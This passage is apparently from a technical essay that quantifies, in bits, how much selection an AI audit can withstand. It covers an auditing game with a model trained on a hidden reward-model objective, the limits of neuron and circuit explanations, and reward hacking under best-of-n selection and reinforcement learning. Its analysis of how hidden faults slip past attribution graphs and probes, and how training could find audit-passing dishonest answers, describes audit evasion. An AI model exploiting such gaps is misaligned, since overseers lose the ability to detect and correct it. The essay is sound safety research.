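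Four "blue teams" then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to identify more than 90% of the 52 errors and trace an odd behaviour, ending poems with verses about the poem itself, to the model's beliefs about reward models. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which one document in 10,000 was invented. Finding those documents was the decisive step for all three.

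| Team | Access | Found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data and sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | More than 70 |

On Team 1, one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and read through the most active features. After almost 200 of them, the researcher reached one that responded to text about errors in reward models, and the examples for that feature led to the invented documents. Team 2 listed the model's odd habits in a prompt, and a similar feature was the eighth most active on that prompt. Team 3 got the model to mention reward models by starting its answers with words that suggested a private scratchpad, then planned a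 keyword search of the data. A recurring fictional name, an accident of the set-up, led the team to the documents slightly sooner.

Team 1's speed may not show that the inventory had revealed hidden knowledge. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query for a small search model that ranks documents by similarity in meaning, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The search model had no access to the audited model, so its ranking could not have drawn on anything hidden there. Finding one document in 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, and if a search ranks that document 20th, the reader has to supply only 4.3 of them.

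The inventory was more useful when the auditor had only an example of the behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) explains that searching the data for a recipe with out-of-place chocolate finds only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some about errors in reward models. Changing the strength of these features also changed the behaviour, though often in the opposite direction from what Marks and colleagues expected.

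The most striking reduction came from restricting the search to features active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Of 1 million features, 83 were active on this marker in more than 90% of ordinary chats, and two of these concerned errors in reward models. Finding one of the two among a million features takes 18.9 bits, and restricting the search to the 83 provides 13.6 of those bits. An auditor who read the 83 in random order would reach one of the two after 28 on average. However, Marks and colleagues thought of looking there only after they had seen such a feature active on the marker, so the result does not show that an auditor would have known where to look.

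The game provides very little information about what a clean audit is worth. All four teams examined the same faulty model. Even if the three teams with data access count as independent tests, three successes out of three are consistent with a false-pass rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence, which gives a budget of 0.7 bits. Nobody audited a sound model, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If one feature in 10,000 looks sinister by chance, a dictionary of a million features would contain about 100 that do. The invented documents also helped the auditors, because they gave the autoencoder clear examples from which to learn the feature and explained its meaning to the people interpreting it. A fault that arose gradually from ordinary training might leave no such documents.

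The quality of the inventory also depended on the data used to build it. The teams' autoencoders learned from a mixture that was 96.6% pretraining text, with some chat data. Marks and colleagues later found that autoencoders trained only on the pretraining text had better features for the errors. They guess that even a little chat data causes detailed features of the assistant to merge into vague ones.

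### Readable neurons and the length of the list

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a model's own neurons seemed unreadable. A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward layer. When active, it adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation, to the running state that the layers share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

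In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers misread such examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

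*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, supports part of this picture. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An auditor could therefore interpret individual neurons, but might need to interpret many of them.

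An inventory of neurons needs no second network or learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of a sparse autoencoder. Auditors can also measure more easily what a neuron inventory leaves out, by switching off the omitted neurons and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

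The list can still be long, however. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 neurons at each layer. Specifying which ones takes about 1,600 bits per layer for each token, compared with 728 for the autoencoder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons each model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. For the largest model, the list alone takes about a million bits per token. Separate autoencoders at all 62 of its layers, each with 64 active features out of 65,536, would take about 45,000, although they would leave reconstruction errors.

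Auditors would also need reliable descriptions of the neurons. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write them. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing texts that activated a neuron from random ones. Simulating a neuron's strong activations token by token from its description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Descriptions this accurate can guide an investigation, but they could still miss something important.

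Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so the 2–4% of poles left unexplained number roughly 65,000 to 130,000. A fault could depend on a few of these, or on the attention layers, which a list of feed-forward neurons does not cover. Even a neuron that seems well understood may also have a rare second role that researchers miss. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how readable neurons look depends on the prompts researchers study. If a second role appears in one prompt out of 100,000, a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including it.

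*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the inner workings of leading models at less than 0.01%. That figure need not contradict Cammarata's 90%, since someone can know what most parts of a machine respond to without knowing how they work together. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break whole models down into components, and towards monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

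Readable neurons give auditors a better list to work from, but auditors still have to choose which neurons to use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text, without training on labels. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been given extra training, where comparing each model with its original version narrowed the search.

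## How many bits a circuit-level account carries

Unlike a feature inventory, a circuit-level account includes the links between parts. Researchers can trace these links in an ordinary model or train a model with so few connections that people can read them.

### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each feature reads the model's running state at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The features can therefore replace the neurons, which gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

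For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then correct the replacement so that it matches the original exactly. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original's activations. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, at their values in the original. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, words in the prompt and error terms. A feature's contribution to a later one is its activation times the weight of the connection between them.

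These contributions are the arrows of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so an algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this account, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

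### The bits in a graph

Suppose a pruned graph has 200 nodes and 600 links. Influence runs only from earlier nodes to later ones, so there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible links. Specifying which 600 are present takes log₂ C(19,900, 600), or about 3,900 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Naming the 200 nodes takes about 3,700 more bits if they come from a dictionary of 30 million features, the size used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Recording the strength of each link on a 16-level scale adds 2,400 bits, for a total of about 10,000 output bits.

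Many pruned graphs are larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Specifying the links alone in a graph with 500 nodes and 20,000 links would take about 79,000 bits. All these bits describe how the model chose one token after one prompt.

Adding nodes makes the account more complete, but with diminishing returns. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness as the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes. The table shows their results for one prompt at four levels of pruning. The last column assumes a dictionary of 10 million features.

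| Nodes kept | Completeness | Bits to name the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 58% | 530 |
| 55 | 70% | 1,040 |
| 137 | 83% | 2,410 |
| 236 | 87% | 3,960 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 takes about 500 bits and raises completeness by 12 percentage points, but going from 137 to 236 takes three times as many bits and raises it by only 4 points.

A path that the features explain only in part still adds to the completeness score. A stricter score counts only the influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. One representative graph scored 80% on completeness before pruning but 61% on the stricter score.

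### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, their findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they looked for rhyme planning, they found features for the planned words in about half of the poems. The model may not have planned in the other half, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

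Fixing the attention patterns creates another gap, because the graph shows what information the model moved between words but not why it moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features.

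The error terms cause the most trouble on unusual prompts, where the transcoder is least accurate. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled text, that the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and it answers a question when features for familiar names suppress them. An auditor who looked only at active features could miss a fault that switches off a safeguard.

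Circuits built from neurons have no error terms, because neurons are part of the original model. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference for the correct verb form in simple sentences. They also reproduced the Dallas result with small sets of neurons. But a circuit that reproduces a model's preferred answer may not explain its unlikely ones. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026), Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues found that a small part of the network can reconstruct only the most probable outputs. This matters for audits because a harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would still occur about 100 times in a million conversations.

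### Circuits in weight-sparse networks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. To test a circuit, they fixed every node outside it at its average activation. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

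The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. Specifying 9 links among 12 ordered nodes takes about 35 bits. This account is less than a hundredth the length of the 600-link list, yet it explains the model's behaviour on a whole task instead of one prompt, so the number of output bits is a poor measure of how much an account covers.

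A second circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues used this account to predict that a very long list, an input outside the original task, would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

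The coverage is still narrow. Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The string circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four components and the rest of the network, so the account leaves out some of what those components do. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable ordinary models, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match frontier models. They suggest training a sparse model to imitate a larger one on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception.

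Later papers report similar results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the target word, but removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 of the 16. In some of the others, backup pathways preserved much of the prediction. An auditor who found such a circuit harmless would still need to check the backup pathways.

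### More than one circuit for a behaviour

Extra detail in an account is useful only if it reflects the model and not the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five language models. Coarse circuits, made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, were stable from one example of a task to the next. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks but varied from example to example. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the others.

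Li and Subramani also compared two standard methods for finding circuits, and the choice of method changed the resulting circuit more than the choice of task did. They measured overlap as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. The two methods' coarse circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

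Networks that behave identically can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 small networks that all learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Some of this variety may be superficial, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits with different structures can be interchangeable in function. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. An auditor therefore cannot require a sound model to match one fixed circuit diagram.

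### Proofs from explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its performance. They trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models were 99.92% accurate on average. Each learned to pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and to copy whatever it attended to.

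The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. A compact proof uses the explanation to group inputs and assumes the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that if such a model is right on certain related inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the original input, so the proof only has to check those simpler cases.

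An even shorter proof uses the finding that small numbers have little effect on the model's output when a much larger one is present. It treats all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes that each group has its worst possible effect. The table gives the average results.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% | About 1 billion |
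| Check inputs with up to three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | About 8,000 |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points weaker. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is 25 points weaker. The last column shows how many values someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the explanation's structure is right.

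In one case, better use of the explanation strengthened the guarantee without lengthening the proof. Gross and colleagues knew that some of the model's internal quantities hardly vary with one of the input numbers. They split each quantity into an average and a small remainder, then used a worst-case bound only for the remainder. This step raised the accuracy guaranteed by the third proof from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

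Such a guarantee also withstands any amount of selection, because the false-pass rate is zero for the property in the theorem. The argument holds for any weights the model might have, so a developer could train a million models, keep the one with the best guarantee and still rely on it. But the property here is average accuracy, and a guarantee of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs, so it could miss a fault that appears on only a few. To prove that a language model is not deceptive, someone would first have to define deception precisely enough for a theorem.

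### Extending the proofs

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the method to small networks trained on group operations, such as combining rearrangements of five objects. Its more complete explanation of the networks gives shorter proofs and tighter guarantees than earlier explanations. But in both studies, researchers had to write each proof strategy by hand.

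*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. At each layer, the proof takes the largest possible error from the previous layer, multiplies it by the most the current layer could amplify it, and adds any new error. If every layer could double an error and added 0.01 of its own, the upper bound on the error after ten layers would be 10.2, even if the actual error stayed close to 0.01. For a 33-million-parameter language model, the method gives a meaningful guarantee for a single feed-forward layer but none for the whole model. Gross and colleagues had run into the same problem in their one-layer models when they approximated several matrices separately.

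Part of the new error arises because several features act on one neuron at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that a training penalty raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. That should help with future proofs, but the guarantees for whole language models remain vacuous. Separately, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous region of inputs.

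### Passing a detailed audit by accident

A longer account isn't necessarily harder to satisfy by accident, because a misaligned model only needs a graph that the auditor accepts, and the auditor may accept an enormous number. A random choice of 600 links would match a given graph with a probability of only about 2⁻³⁹⁰⁰, but the probability of matching any acceptable graph could be much higher.

Suppose 590 of the 600 links concern grammar and facts and are the same in aligned and misaligned models, so only the other ten can reveal the fault. If each of the ten looks harmless in half of misaligned models, independently of the others, then 1 in 1,024 misaligned models passes the audit and the selection budget is 10 bits. If all ten belong to one mechanism, so they look harmless or suspicious together, half of misaligned models pass and the budget is 1 bit.

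Circuits vary between aligned models, so strict checking also rejects many of these models, as a long feature checklist does. If each of the ten links independently has a 90% chance of looking right in an aligned model, passing all ten checks provides 8.5 bits of evidence, but only 35% of aligned models pass.

The account also has to cover the behaviour in question. Suppose a fault is active on a prompt and a graph reveals it only a quarter of the time, which is the share of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight. One graph then has a false-pass rate of 75%, which gives a budget of 0.4 bits. Ten graphs would give 4.2 bits if their misses were independent, but if the fault works through attention, all ten may miss it for the same reason. And if the fault appears on only 1 prompt in 1,000 and the auditor doesn't know which, graphs for 100 random prompts have less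 than a 10% chance of including it.

Finally, someone has to read the account. According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Language models can do some of this work. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that traces circuits, groups their parts and describes each group in words. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu had a language model group the features in graphs for 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and it recovered the intermediate step in 97. They also annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had another model flag the interesting ones for people to review. If an automated reader missed 3% of faulty steps and each miss led to a pass, the budget could not exceed about 5 bits, however detailed the graphs were. A hidden fault would probably be harder to recognise than the state in a question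 about capitals.

If the reader reduces the graph to a pass/fail verdict, that verdict has one output bit and its own false-pass rate. If the reader passes 10% of misaligned models, the audit can withstand 3.3 bits of selection, the same as a probe with that error rate. The mechanism may still be hard for a model to disguise, but that depends on how much the behaviour relies on it, not on how long the description is.

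Readers can get more from the account by using it to predict what the model will do on new inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists. If a mistaken account had an even chance of getting each prediction right by luck, and the predictions were independent, each correct one would add one bit of evidence that the account is right.

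## How many bits retraining and training apply

An audit that passes 10% of misaligned models has a budget of 3.3 bits. A developer who retrains a model a few times and keeps the best version applies about that much selection. Reinforcement learning can give a model hundreds of thousands of bits, but those bits measure something different.

### Choosing among trained models

Choosing the model with the cleanest audit from a set of five applies log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of selection. If all five were misaligned and the audit wrongly passed 10% of misaligned models, there would be a 41% chance that at least one passed, assuming independent errors.

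It is hard to say how many candidates developers compare in practice, and Anthropic's case for its audits does not rest on that number. Researchers publish such counts for their own experiments, although they usually select on task scores instead of internal readings. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried seven learning rates for each version of their method and kept the best, which is 2.8 bits. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) saved a checkpoint every 10 steps of a run of about 88 steps and averaged the scores of the best three. Choosing three of eight checkpoints is 1.4 bits, and probably less in effect, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. The largest count so far in this setting comes from Anthropic's automated researchers, whose teams each chose from about 150 training methods, or 7 bits.

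Several rounds of selection can apply more bits than one large pool. Suppose a developer trains five variants, keeps the best, trains five variants of that one, and does this three times. If each round's improvement adds to the last, the total is 3 × log₂ 5 ≈ 7.0 bits from 15 trained models. Choosing once from a pool of 15 would apply only 3.9 bits. Ten rounds would apply 23 bits, compared with 5.6 for choosing once from the same 50 models. A count of trained models can therefore understate the selection when each round builds on the previous winner.

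### One bit per episode

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and receives a reward after each attempt, or episode. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an essay by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that each episode supplies only about one bit of information.

The argument applies to policy-gradient methods, whose updates are the product of two quantities. The first is the gradient that makes the model's answer more likely, which depends only on the answer and the current weights. The second is the advantage, a single number for how much better the reward was than expected. Only the advantage depends on the reward function, so the update carries information about that function only through this number. If the advantage has B distinguishable values, an episode supplies at most log₂ B bits, however many weights change.

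One of the company's mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, that is 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That is about 5.3 million answers, or 5.3 million bits at the same rate.

Thinking Machines tested the idea with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The smallest add-on for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, and training it taught the model mathematics as well as full training did. Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the add-on had room for about 6 million bits. The result is consistent with the one-bit estimate but does not confirm it, because the add-on would also have had room for ten bits per episode.

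If a developer adds a pass-or-fail audit verdict to the reward, then by the same argument each episode gives training at most one bit of information about the audit. This limit is weak over a whole run, because a linear probe at one layer can hold at most about 27,000 bits from its labels, and 320,000 verdicts could in principle convey all of them.

### Why one bit is an upper limit

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that a yes-or-no reward supplies a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% or 90%, it supplies 0.47 bits, and at 1% or 99% only 0.08. If every answer passes an audit, or every answer fails, the results give training no further information about the audit.

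Repeated attempts at one problem also give overlapping information. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) considers tasks with one correct final answer. If a model produces K answers, at most one of the distinct answers is correct, so the K rewards can form at most K + 1 patterns and supply at most log₂(K + 1) bits. For 32 answers, that is about 5 bits instead of 32, which reduces the total for the mathematics run from 320,000 to about 50,000. With 1,000 equally likely answers and 32 different guesses, the group supplies only 0.36 bits, because all the guesses are usually wrong. The log₂(K + 1) limit need not apply to an audit, which could flag any combination of the 32 answers.

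A few episodes can also be far more informative than the average. If one answer in a million passes, an episode supplies about 0.00002 bits on average, but a pass supplies 20 bits. The machine learning researcher Rishabh Agarwal, whom the post quotes, argues that confirming such a rare solution should change the weights more than confirming a common one.

By these counts, reinforcement learning is inefficient. The Oxford essay estimates that a model gets about 3 bits per token from ordinary pretraining on text, but less than 0.0001 bits per token from reinforcement learning with episodes of 10,000 tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning still improves models quickly because the few bits in a reward all concern success, while nearly all the bits in pretraining concern details that don't matter to the task. Reinforcement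 learning can therefore improve a model greatly, but only where the base model is already a few bits away from the wanted behaviour and so sometimes succeeds.

That explanation is speculative, but it suggests that training is likely to find a way of evading an audit only if the model produces it often enough to appear during the run. If 1 in 10,000 answers earns the task reward dishonestly and still passes the audit, a run of 320,000 episodes would contain about 32 such answers for training to reinforce. If only 1 in a billion did, the run would probably contain none.

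### Richer feedback

The one-bit limit comes from the form of the reward, so developers can raise it by giving more detailed feedback.

| Feedback on one episode | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 |
| Score stored as a 16-bit number | 16 |
| Pass or fail for each of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 |
| Written critique of 1,024 tokens | 17,600 |

The last figure comes from Ye and colleagues, who multiply 1,024 tokens by the roughly 17.2 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 150,000. They stress that the result is the channel's capacity and that the usable information may be far smaller.

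In one experiment, researchers had a language model either score answers from 1 to 10 or write advice, then trained another model on the scores or the advice. The advice can carry more than 5,000 times as many bits as the scores. In one comparison on the AlpacaEval benchmark, scores raised the trained model's win rate from 34.5% to 37.3%, while advice raised it to 40.0%, about twice the gain. When GPT-4o gave the feedback, scores did slightly better than advice on the same benchmark. The two methods also change the weights differently, so even the larger gain from advice in the first comparison may not come from the extra bits.

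The proof of the one-bit limit does not apply when a developer lets gradients pass through a probe, because the update then depends on more than one number from the audit. The gradient of a linear probe's score with respect to the activations is the probe's weight vector multiplied by a constant. With 4,096 weights stored at 16 bits each, a single step can transmit up to 65,536 bits, which pass-or-fail verdicts would need tens of thousands of episodes to convey. Later steps repeat the same weights, so the total does not keep growing.

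### A change of 208 bits

Another measure is the number of bits needed to write down what training changed. Morris and colleagues, at Meta's FAIR laboratory, trained only 13 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters. Each number takes 16 bits, so the update is 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91%.

Their method splits each weight matrix into its main directions of action, then recombines those directions using fixed random matrices. The 13 trained numbers determine how much of each random matrix to add, and many layers share the same numbers. Anyone who already has the original model and the random matrices needs only the 208 bits to reconstruct the trained model.

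Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four answers per problem each time, so the rewards supplied at most 90,000 bits. The update could hold at most 208 of them. With 13 numbers, supervised training on worked solutions did much worse, reaching 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from worked solutions has to use capacity on irrelevant details of the text, which rewards filter out.

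The improvement is smaller by some measures. In a second set of experiments, the model with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8% on GSM8K, compared with a baseline of 88.2% taken from earlier work. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, however, training the 13 numbers raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full training. The pretraining data for Qwen models may also have included similar problems, which would make the wanted behaviour easier to reach.

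Selection within this family of updates is at most 208 bits. There are 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, and if one in a thousand works as well as the trained one, training applied only about 10 bits of selection. Even so, the result undermines any argument that an update is too small to defeat an audit. A 26-byte change can noticeably alter what a model does, and the experiment gives no reason to assume that hiding a fault would take more.

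### How overoptimization rises and falls

None of these counts shows when optimization begins to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back 10% of the comparisons and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

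They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They used reinforcement learning in one set of experiments and best-of-n selection with up to 60,000 answers per prompt in the other. Selecting the best of 60,000 answers applies 15.9 bits of selection and gives a KL divergence of 14.4 bits.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher than that of "A sponge", but its gold score was −0.34.

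Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence in nats. The rise in gold score was approximately

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

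The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak value of d for best-of-n and at e (2.72) times the peak value for reinforcement learning. Because KL divergence is d squared, these points are at 4 and 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

If the best-of-n curve peaked at 4 nats, the best number of answers to sample would be about 150, or 7.2 selection bits. The gain would not disappear until 16 nats, which takes about 24 million answers, or 24.5 selection bits. Going somewhat past the peak does much less harm than going far past it.

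Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways the true reward can change as n increases in best-of-n: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once, but this is not always true. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score is between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. The chance of selecting a good answer is 20% with one candidate, 24% with two, 0.3% with 20, and almost 100% with 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The claim does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. A developer would have to know that an audit meets this condition before relying on a single turning point.

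### Why proxies with the same output differ

Each of these proxies outputs one number, so the number of output bits cannot explain why some withstood more optimization than others. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had later and higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as size increased.

The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. If α/β is 3 and β falls by 10%, the KL divergence at the peak nearly doubles for reinforcement learning and rises by 23% for best-of-n.

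More training data also helped, provided that it was new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstood the same optimization, whatever their size and training data. If probes behaved this way, developers could use held-out loss as an early indication of how much selection a probe could withstand.

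Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K nats, the expected gain is at most

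σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the optimizer can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model does not increase the bound. When there are many relevant comparisons, each doubling of the data increases the useful KL divergence by about one bit.

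To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold score reached in best-of-n searches with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, a line in log M explained 99.0%, and a line in M explained 57.1%. The experiment therefore strongly supports slow growth but barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

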